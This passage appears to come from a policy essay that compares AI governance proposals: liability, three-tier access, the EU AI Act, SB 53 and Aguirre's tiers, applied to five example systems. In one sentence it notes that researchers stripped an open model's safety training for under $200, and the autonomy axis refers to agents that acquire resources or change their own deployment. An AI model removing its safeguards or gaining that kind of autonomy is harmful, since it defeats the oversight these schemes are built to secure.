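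Strict liability gives a developer a reason to make its systems safer in ways that no regulator has thought of. It works less well against the largest disasters, because a company worth €5 billion that causes €100 billion of damage can pay only a twentieth of it. It also fails if nobody survives to sue. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong main tool for large-scale risks and wants regulation to take over from it. Amodei would keep ordinary fault-based liability alongside regulation.

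### Tiers for access

Chai Toh and Vasu Jain, of the SAFE AI Foundation, propose three tiers of access to AI capabilities, which public bodies such as national AI safety institutes would assign. Anyone could download systems for learning, which would have deliberately limited abilities. Researchers and businesses would register to use more capable systems for exploration, under conditions that tighten as capability rises. Only vetted organisations could use frontier systems. Their access would be recorded, the operator could withdraw it, and nobody could download the weights.

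Four axes determine a system's tier. The capability axis combines compute, general benchmarks and tests for dangerous capabilities, and the last of these counts most for systems near the frontier. The autonomy axis runs from a system that only answers prompts (level 0) to one that can acquire resources, create other agents or change its own deployment (level 4). The domain axis raises the tier of systems for fields such as biological design, defence, finance and critical infrastructure. The last axis combines the system's declared purpose with evidence of its safety, including whether its safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning.

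A system's highest rating on any axis determines its tier. A model with modest general ability therefore goes in the top tier if its field is dangerous enough, and a developer can't lower a frontier model's tier by declaring that it is for education. Averaging the ratings would hide narrow dangers. Toh and Jain have good reason to focus on access, since researchers removed the safety training from one large open model for less than $200 of computing.

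The rule can also be far too strict. It puts any system that a developer offers for autonomous operation in the top tier, so an agent that spends weeks sorting newsletters without supervision would need the same vetted access as a frontier model. The rule also uses only the highest score on any axis, so a system with several moderate scores gets the same tier as a system with one. Aguirre's count includes combinations, but it gives every combination of two properties the same tier.

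### Five systems under three schemes

The table applies the wording of the EU Act, SB 53 and Aguirre's proposal to five systems. The classifications are the author's readings, not regulators' rulings. The SB 53 classifications assume a developer with revenue above $500 million.

| System | EU AI Act | SB 53 | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | No special duties, unless it becomes part of a product such as a medical device | Not covered | RT-1 |
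| Self-driving car that outperforms human drivers | High-risk in principle, but vehicle law sets most of the duties | Not covered | RT-2 |
| Frontier model used only for chat | Systemic risk, if training took more than 10²⁵ operations | Covered, if training took more than 10²⁶ operations | RT-3, if people could easily make it autonomous |
| The same model as an autonomous agent | The same class, plus high-risk duties if the agent's use is on the list | The same as for chat | RT-3 |
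| Open-weight biological design model | Probably no special duties | Not covered | RT-1, though Aguirre would probably move some of these models higher |

The schemes differ least in how they treat AlphaFold, the protein-structure predictor. According to Aguirre, training it took about a hundred-thousandth as much compute as training GPT-4. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would put AlphaFold at about 1/500,000 of California's threshold. Aguirre assigns it to RT-1 because it predicts protein shapes so well, but that tier imposes no duties before training and often none afterwards.

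SB 53 doesn't cover the self-driving car because the car's software is not a general model. This omission seems minor, since California already has separate permits for driverless cars and a car is very unlikely to kill 50 people in one incident. EU law covers the car because its software is a safety component, while Aguirre's proposal covers it because it is both autonomous and highly skilled. His count of such traits puts the car in the same tier as an oracle that knows more science than any human but can't act. The two could do very different kinds of harm, so their safety cases would have to reflect differences that the tier doesn't capture.

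For the chat model, the EU and California rules differ only in the training-compute threshold they use. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations falls under the stricter EU rules but outside SB 53, even if it leads every benchmark. Aguirre's tier depends on whether someone could easily turn the model into an agent, which takes only a short program for most language models.

None of the three schemes puts the agent in a higher class than the chat model just because it acts without supervision. The EU and California sort the underlying model, which is the same in both products. The EU adds duties for listed uses, such as screening job applicants, but paying a furniture wholesaler's invoices isn't one of them. Toh and Jain's autonomy axis doesn't separate the two products because the model's capability already puts both in the top tier.

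Aguirre has a good reason to treat a model restricted to chat like one that can take actions, because a customer or thief could remove the restriction. But in this author's judgement, his scheme gives too little credit for restrictions that a developer can enforce. A company that hosts its model, keeps the weights secure and allows only chat creates less risk today than one that sells the same model with access to bank accounts. If both face the same duties, the careful company has less reason to restrict its model. A safe harbour for passive systems could reward that restriction, but Aguirre's version requires the system to stay passive even after modest changes.

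The rules leave their largest gap around the biological design model. Under the Commission's rough test, a general-purpose model generates text, speech, images or video, but this model generates genetic sequences. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but its criteria apply only to general-purpose models. SB 53 requires both generality and far more compute than this model used. By Aguirre's count, the model is strong only in intelligence, like the protein-structure predictor, though he adds that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. He would give open-weight models no exemption and would have regulators assume that users will remove any safeguards they can. Toh and Jain's proposal comes closest to covering the model deliberately, because its domain axis could place the model in the top tier and stop its developer from publishing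 the weights.

In the author's judgement, the danger lies in one specific ability, so neither compute nor a count of broad properties can fix this problem. A rule could instead require developers of biological models to test for the abilities that Pannu and colleagues identified as potential contributors to a pandemic. Developers would have to test before they publish the weights, while they can still decide not to. Most protein-structure predictors would pass with little work, but a model that could help design a more dangerous virus would face restrictions even if it were small, narrow and passive.
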